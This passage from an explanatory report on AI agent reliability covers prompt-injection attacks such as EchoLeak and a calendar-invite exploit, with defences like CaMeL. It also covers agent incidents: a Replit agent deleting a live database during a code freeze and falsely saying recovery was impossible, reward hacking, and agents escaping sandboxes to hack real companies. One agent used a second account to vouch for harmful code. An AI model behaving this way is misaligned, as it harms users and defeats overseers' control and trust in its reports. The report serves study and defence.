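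Rabanser and colleagues gave the models 165 general assistant tasks from a test called GAIA, which involve activities such as browsing the web and working with files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 that contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names.

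| Dimension | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, took similar actions and cost similar amounts | Outcomes varied even for the newest models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up when tools failed, formats changed or instructions were worded differently | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many did worse with reworded instructions |
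| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules and how serious the results were | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Over two years of releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that better models aren't automatically more dependable and that developers may have to work on reliability separately.

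This evidence is important but easy to misread, because the scores are designed to exclude how often an agent succeeds. For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five times scores 1, the same as one that succeeds all five times. If a new version of the failing agent succeeds three times out of five, its score falls to 0.04, even though most users would prefer it. A flat reliability score therefore means that agents' behaviour on a given task is about as hard to predict as it was in 2024, even if they now fail less often.

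The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The newest models it tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are no longer the best available. The findings about wording still deserve attention because a customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same service as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and a benchmark score based on a single wording cannot show whether this happens.

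### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted, and the agent wrote and ran the code. Gil reports in Gizmodo that Lemkin began posting about the experiment on 11 July.

A week later Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his company's live database. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when he had told the agent to change nothing. Nolan (2025) reported the incident for Fortune in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin said the agent also fabricated reports and user data, and told him that recovery was impossible.

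That last statement was false. Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, recounts that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, tried to restore the database and got his data back. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He also said the company had backups.

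The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have abandoned data that still existed. It also shows why an agent's own report is poor evidence of whether a task went well. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". The reasons a language model gives can be wrong, and these may have nothing to do with what caused the deletion, though many headlines repeated them as a confession.

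Whatever led the model to disobey the code freeze, the freeze was only text in its input, and the agent still had working access to the live database. Masad said that an agent "in development" had deleted data from "the production database", meaning the live one. A credential that covered only a test copy would have prevented the loss even if the model ignored the instruction.

Other companies' agents have made serious mistakes too. A few days after the Replit incident, Vanlightly came across a case where Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

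### Long tasks that agents complete

Agents also do valuable work that lasts for hours or days. In August 2026 Google (2026) announced that teams of agents running on its Gemini 3.7 Flash model had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proof is more than 40 pages long. The agents could criticise and revise one another's work, and a program called Lean checked the finished proof. If every step had to be right the first time, success would be very unlikely by the *p*ⁿ calculation. But a wrong attempt uses only time and computing, so the relevant measure is pass@*k*, and *k* can be large.

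As noted earlier, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks that take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring may be easier partly because a mistake in reading a chart does not break anything that later steps rely on.

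These are OpenAI's own estimates, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays the company's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Still, in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer's help and a 2024 model. An agent that fails on more than half of long tasks can be worth having when an expert is there to discard the failures.

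The figures from inside companies are far below METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. The figures are hard to compare directly because the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustments, and METR times people who are new to a project. An expert insider may do the same job up to ten times faster, which makes it count as a much shorter task. That would explain much of the gap between 16 minutes and 4 hours, but probably not all. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

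### Why averages hide the worst failures

Suppose the online shop is choosing between two agents that each handle 99% of complaints correctly, so each makes about 100 mistakes over 10,000 complaints. One agent's mistakes are all late replies, while the other's are 99 late replies and one deleted order database. They have the same average success rate, and the same pass^*k* if their mistakes are spread over the tasks in the same way.

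The shop is also unlikely to discover the difference through testing. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous action on each task, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without one is 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 tasks, so the shop would need about that many tests without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model 130 times on τ-bench under ordinary conditions, five times on each of 26 tasks. Even if none of those runs had contained a severe failure, that would show with the same confidence only that the rate was below about 2.3%, and the evidence would be weaker still if the five runs of a task tend to go the same way.

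A busy shop whose agent handles 300 complaints a day reaches 30,000 in 100 days. By then, the shop has a 95% chance of having had at least one disaster, though the agent may have passed every test before the shop started using it.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score so that good average behaviour can't make up for a rare catastrophe. They also argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but the researchers would consider it unacceptable if it acted alone.

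The shop can do more to limit the damage from a disaster than to make one less likely. Lemkin got his database back because Replit had a backup, not because the agent behaved well afterwards. A daily backup and a credential that can't delete tables would protect the shop's orders whether the true rate of disasters is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Neither would help with a payment to the wrong person or an email that reveals a customer's address, so for those the shop needs a check before the agent acts.

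## Can outsiders redirect an agent through the material it reads?

Outsiders can redirect an agent through the material it reads, and no known defence stops this completely without restricting what the agent does. Reliability tests usually don't account for people trying to make the agent fail. But an agent that handles email, web pages or shared files reads text written by strangers, who can insert text meant to be treated as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

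### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The harness puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one record, which the model reads as a single sequence of tokens. Labels mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but the labels are tokens too. Training can teach a model to give tool results less authority, but nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will.

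Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command into the name field and make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. They can't do the same for a language model because it has only one input. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that they can't reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

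Training a model to ignore every instruction in a tool result would not work either. When the travel assistant got a date wrong, the booking system's error message included an instruction to write dates as YYYY-MM-DD, and the model was right to follow it. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

The term "prompt injection" now also has a wider meaning. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI calls it "direct" injection when users themselves try to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" injection when the text arrives through a tool. The indirect form is the one that lets an outsider act against the user.

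### An email addressed to the assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant calls a tool that reads the inbox, and the harness adds twenty messages to the record. One looks like an advertisement but contains a paragraph addressed to AI assistants, perhaps in white letters on a white background. The paragraph presents an extra task as part of what the user wants. If the model treats it that way, its next output is a tool call for that task. The harness runs the call as it would any other, and the model then writes an ordinary summary.

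Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example in which the extra task is to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a less noticeable attack, in which a fake marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. The harness's log contains the evidence, but few people read the log of a task that seems to have gone well.

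The same paragraph could also mislead a chatbot with no tools, but the chatbot could only produce a bad summary. The assistant can do more harm because it has access to the user's accounts.

In computer security, this situation is called the confused deputy. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The computer had confirmed that the compiler had permission but had no way to check whose request it was carrying out.

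The email assistant is a deputy of this kind. The mail server receives a valid token and sends the messages, even though the request began with a stranger with no access to the account. Agents are also easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, because almost any text they read can contain a request.

Outsiders who redirect an agent can use it to steal data if it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, contact with untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email assistant that can read and send mail has all three. Loading an image can also send data out, because the request goes to whoever runs the image's web address, and that address can contain stolen text. Willison's example of a single tool with all three is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments that anyone can write, open private code and publish changes.

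Stopping an agent from sending data out protects secrets, but an attacker can still use the agent to do harm inside the account. An attacker who wants to delete files or make the user miss a deadline doesn't need to receive any data.

### EchoLeak and a calendar invitation

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, chats and documents. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak (Willison, 2025). An attacker only had to send an employee one email. When Copilot later used that email to answer a question, the email's text could make Copilot collect private information and put it into a web address, which the employee's software then loaded without the employee clicking on anything.

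In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past both Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its removal of outside links. The security company Field Effect says the attack put at risk chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not need to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

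The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a January 2026 case in which researchers at Miggo Security sent a target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The attack needed no web address. It began when the user asked Google's assistant, Gemini, a question such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar, created a new event, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could see the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

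Vendors usually respond by closing the route the data took. This is quick but leaves the cause in place, and Copilot has had more flaws since EchoLeak. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, June 2026) reports one that exposed company files and login codes, and *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) describes three related methods. The routes can be hard to foresee. The security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's isolated workspaces could all leave notes in the same internal software store. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains how the researchers used those notes to send instructions to another person's ChatGPT and to collect that person's email. OpenAI has closed the route.

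Researchers found EchoLeak and the calendar flaw, and neither is known to have hurt anyone. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack can go unnoticed by the victim. At least one company has also put instructions to other people's agents into a live service. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was meant to prevent abuse and that it would stop.

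### How often attacks succeed

Attackers need to succeed only once, so pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, measures their prospects better than the success rate of a single attempt. The table gives results for models released in September 2026, with the number of attempts and the defences in place. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, supplied the attacks for every row except the last two, which come from Anthropic's own test.

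| Test | Model | Defences | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected attacks on coding, tools and screen control | Claude Fable 5.1 | General misuse filters, none for injection | 1 | 0.1% |
| The same | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | 15 | 1.0% |
| Nearly the same set | GPT-6 Astra | A version with safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
| Attacker trained on the test's coding tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | No injection filter | 200 per task | At least once on 38 of 40 tasks |
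| The same | Claude Fable 5.1 | Injection filter | 200 per task | At least once on 36 of 40 tasks |
| Attacker trained on the test's screen-control tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | With or without injection filter | 200 per task | At least once on 2 of 14 tasks |
| Anthropic's web browser test | Claude Fable 5.1 | No injection filter | 10 per task | At least once on 10 of 110 tasks |
| The same | Claude Fable 5.1 | Auto mode | 10 per task | None |

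The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's system card, and the figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two companies did not run their models under identical conditions, so 1.0% and 8.5% are only roughly comparable.

The collected attacks come from public competitions. Dziemian and colleagues describe the first, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, and at least once against every model. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas. But they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack.

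A fixed collection of attacks has the opposite fault, because the attacker can't revise an attack that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an automated attacker up to 64 tries at each of 1,024 tasks. The original attacks worked on 2.05% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.59% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which made Haiku look safer. After revision, they worked on 31% against Sonnet and 79% against Haiku. So a low success rate for old attacks doesn't reliably show which of two models is harder to hijack. The revised attacks worked against Sonnet on 8% of tasks when they tried to change something in an application, and on 41% when they tried only to change its answer.

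Fable 5.1's high coding figures come from attacks that went through older models. When a filter against misuse for hacking or biological weapons flags a request, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the coding test with the stronger attacker. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Still, the misuse filter left users in this test relying on a model that was easier to hijack.

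Even so, models have improved a great deal. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 was controlling a screen without safeguards, and in 57.1% with them. The comparable figure for Fable 5.1 in September was 2 tasks out of 14, or 14%, although the attacker may have changed. Weaker models are still widely used. *INFUSE* (2026), an independent test of 19 models with no defences, found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

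An attacker can also reach many people by email with almost no effort. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. It also argues that real attackers rarely know how their target has set up an agent, and that repeated attempts risk detection. Both points hold for an agent that a company builds for itself, but less so for a product like Copilot, because an attacker can open an account, practise on it in private until something works, and then send the email.

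### Training and filters

The least disruptive defence is to train the model to rank instructions. OpenAI teaches its models that the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and that text from a tool has no authority of its own. To make its models follow this ranking under attack, it built GPT-Red, a model that invents injections, and trained Astra to resist them while still finishing the task. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, with 15 attempts, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The improvement was about eighteenfold on OpenAI's test and threefold on the outside one. The tests measure different things, but a model probably does best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

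Training barely reduces the agent's usefulness, because the agent keeps all its tools and can still adapt its plan. At worst, it ignores instructions the user wanted it to follow, such as the set-up steps in a manual. But training only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and an attacker who finds wording that still works can reuse it.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of the model. Anthropic's injection filter inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, it cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still got through on nearly every task. Auto mode adds a check on the tool calls the model writes, so an attack has to get past both. Filters use computing time and sometimes block harmless work. Willison distrusts products that claim to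 catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". That standard is too harsh for a filter that is one of several layers, though it is right for a filter used alone, since an attacker will keep trying until one attack gets through.

Output checks can be stronger when they look for something specific. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran long automated attacks on systems meant to keep information secret. Every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed, the best after about 250 rounds. Filtering the output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, these attacks came directly from a user, and a filter can recognise a known password far more easily than a private meeting described in new words. An output filter also doesn't prevent an agent from deleting a file.

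### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For "Summarise today's email and send the summary to Priya", the program might be:

```
messages = read_inbox(today)
summary  = reader(messages)
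send_email(to=priya, text=summary)
```

Here `reader` is a second model that sees the messages but has no tools. An instruction in one of the emails can spoil the summary, but it can't add a fourth line to the program or change the recipient, because the model that wrote the program never saw that instruction. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy, which might allow email only to addresses the user supplied. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, which was to tie each permission to the request it was meant for.

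*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible-looking message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from. CaMeL also works with models that a company can't retrain. The paper also finds weaknesses in CaMeL, whose programs use a reduced form of Python that is hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. For instance, whether a program stops with an error may reveal something about the data.

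This design makes an agent less flexible. The planning model can't write a fixed program for "Do whatever my manager's email asks," because the steps depend on a message it isn't allowed to see. The agent that handled the late parcel would be limited too, since it was useful partly for changing its plan after reading the order record. A developer can write some branches in advance, but then the agent starts to resemble an ordinary script. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that allows too much gives no protection. Even with perfect policies, the agent could still produce a false summary, and the user may act on it.

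### Limiting what one agent can combine

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler rule for any agent. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule extends Willison's condition by counting any change, such as a deletion, as well as sending data out.

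Meta works through the choices for an email assistant. The last column adds what an attacker could still try.

| What the assistant gives up | How it works then | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | An attacker can take over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with nothing sensitive | An attacker can use it to send spam |
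| Acting freely | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves a draft | An attacker can corrupt the summary, or hope that the user approves without reading |

The rule's protection doesn't depend on how clever the attack is, because an assistant that cannot see private data cannot leak it, whatever an email contains. The rule would also have covered the calendar attack. Gemini could read strangers' invitations, see private meetings and create events, so it would have needed the user's approval to create the new event.

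But each row removes something people want from an email assistant. An assistant that reads only trusted senders is no use to a shop whose customers are strangers. Read strictly, the rule would also require approval before the assistant marks a message as read, since that is a change. An assistant that asks about every message saves its user little time. People also approve requests less carefully when they get them often, as with Claude Code's permission prompts, and Meta itself warns about people who confirm warnings blindly.

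Changing an agent's permissions during a session can partly solve this problem. Meta suggests that an agent could first research on the open web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The attacker's text may still be in the record at that point, but the agent can no longer send any data out.

A developer can plan such a switch for a product whose tools are fixed. But MCP lets users add tools themselves, and Willison argues that no vendor can protect people who combine them freely.

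## Why do agents take harmful actions nobody asked for?

Agents can do serious harm without an attacker to mislead them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to pass the test. Nobody had asked them to, and many had written in their reasoning beforehand that it was out of bounds. The causes seem fairly ordinary. People leave most limits unstated when they set a goal, and training rewards an agent for finishing. An agent that keeps working on a task it can't finish may turn to methods its user would not have allowed.

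### Unstated limits and rewarded shortcuts

Suppose the online shop tells its agent to have the late parcel traced, but the courier accepts such requests only from the recipient. The agent could report this and stop, or it could fill in the courier's form in the customer's name. The shop has no rule against using a customer's name this way because nobody there thought of it. An employee would probably see the problem without a rule. No owner can write down every such rule, so the agent has to work out most of the limits itself.

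In July, an agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, invented people to put pressure on a stranger without being asked to. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which aims to make them behave as their developers intend, needed to be told not to do such things.

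Missing instructions explain only part of the problem, because models also cross limits that they can state correctly. Another cause is reward hacking, or scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. For a harmless example, suppose a programmer wants a function that calculates how many days late a parcel is. The only test uses a parcel due on 7 December, with 10 December as today's date, and expects the answer 3. An agent could write this:

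```
def days_late(due, today):
    return 3
```

The function passes the test but is wrong for almost every other parcel. A programmer who reads the code will see the trick at once, but a program that only runs the test will score it as fully correct.

Reinforcement learning can then make the trick more common, because it usually weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that is impossible to do as intended. Seven honestly report failure and score 0, and one cheats and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt gets a weight of 0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest reports less likely. If no attempt cheats, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. So a model can learn only to cheat from an impossible task, unless the scoring rewards saying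 that the task is impossible.

OpenAI found real cases like this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular "updated" time, though the site had no control for setting one. The agent took over the machine and changed the time directly. Both agents earned a reward. OpenAI reports that cheating and this kind of probing both increased during training runs that contributed to the incident. It tries to repair faulty tasks, but says there are too many tasks to ensure that each has an intended solution. It also says that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

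Developers also train agents to persist, because a travel assistant that gave up after one rejected date would be useless. But on a blocked task, an agent can run out of permitted options with plenty of time left. If it then has a 1% chance each hour of trying something out of bounds, the chance that it does so at least once within two days is about 38%. A constant chance is a simplification, but OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox.

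### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. To pass a task, an agent has to use one specified weakness to obtain secret text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure the most they could do. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from a shared internal store.

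OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August. It also invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

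OpenAI's timeline begins two months before the attack:

- **8 May:** During training, an agent has to complete a spreadsheet that refers to online files it can't open. It tries to reach the internet through the package store and fails.
- **12 May:** Another agent needs a protein database file that it can't get. It leaves a note in the store asking whether any other agent has the file. The next day, more agents find such notes and begin adding their own.
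- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it.
- **4 July:** Heavy use by agents makes the store fail. The next day, staff discover that someone has gained administrator control of it. They take it offline and block the routes they know about.
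- **7 July:** OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests.

Several people at OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem. OpenAI says that when the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

On the evening of 8 July, after seven hours, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed traces of other agents in the package store, so it posted a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

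Most of them had been given tasks with no known solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs may be impossible to exploit as intended, which would be at least 269 tasks. If that is right, models must have passed dozens of these in some other way.

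The agents soon worked out how to calculate their flags from public information. They could have submitted these and received full marks, because OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked from datasets stored there.

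On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next morning, agents used them to get data out of the company's live systems, and most of the others dropped their own projects to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in, and about 700 took part overall. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private collections of code, but learned little about the scorer. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

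OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues emphasize the agents' interest in the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. Either motive would make this reward hacking, on a scale nobody had documented before. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

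The agents in this case were told that only the specified weakness counted, so unstated limits do not explain their actions. They often acknowledged that they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a real person. So these models could recognise a limit and act on it, but Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely did.

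The agents did not report the attack to a person either. In roughly 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting someone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they saw no way to do it. A tool for reporting a broken task might have helped a few of them, though none of those who considered reporting looked for a way to do it.

A desire for a high score also can't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own task, because the results might help others. An agent concerned only with its own score would have let another agent take the risk. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool and did better by helping one another. That is plausible, but the outside investigators could not examine the training.

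The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and only one had to start a message board for the others to find and join. Even if each agent had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so.

### Claude and the wrong targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. All four happened in exercises from the same outside company. Claude had to find a flag on a fictional organisation's machine and was told that it had no internet access. But the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of it to reach the real systems.

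Anthropic published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet examined this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
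| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that its surroundings were simulated |

The cases have different causes. The instructions never specified which systems were part of the exercise, which seems to have contributed to Opus 4.7's attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that model's record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Opus 4.6 apparently tried to stop but could not, which shows how a task can leave an agent with no way to quit.

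Mythos 5's attacks are harder to excuse. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 wrote more about possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier steps, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it usually failed to when doing so would have meant stopping.

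Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to continue despite possible harm. It could not find a single cause in Claude's training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training records but did not become more common as training went on, so the evidence that training rewarded the behaviour is stronger for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's.

AISI's incident also involved Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. The institute had been running a simulated company network for models to break into, with some safety filters off. Unlike Anthropic, it had given the agents internet access on purpose. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took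 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions belonged to a few connected episodes, so the counts can't be used to compare the models.

In the worst episode, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. It had wrongly inferred from a few matching names that the project was connected to the test. When a bystander warned that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for itself. The project's owner rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

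AISI (2026) then replayed the incident from different points and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model attacked no less often when the researchers told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model almost never raised the possible harm on its own. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, it often said yes, but this did not reliably stop it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI also saw other models carry out similar attacks in simulated tests.

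These replays have an unavoidable weakness. The researchers told the model that it was dealing with a real person, which wasn't true, so a model that ignored the statement may have been reckless or may have correctly recognised a test. The original incident involved a real person, but it happened only once.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

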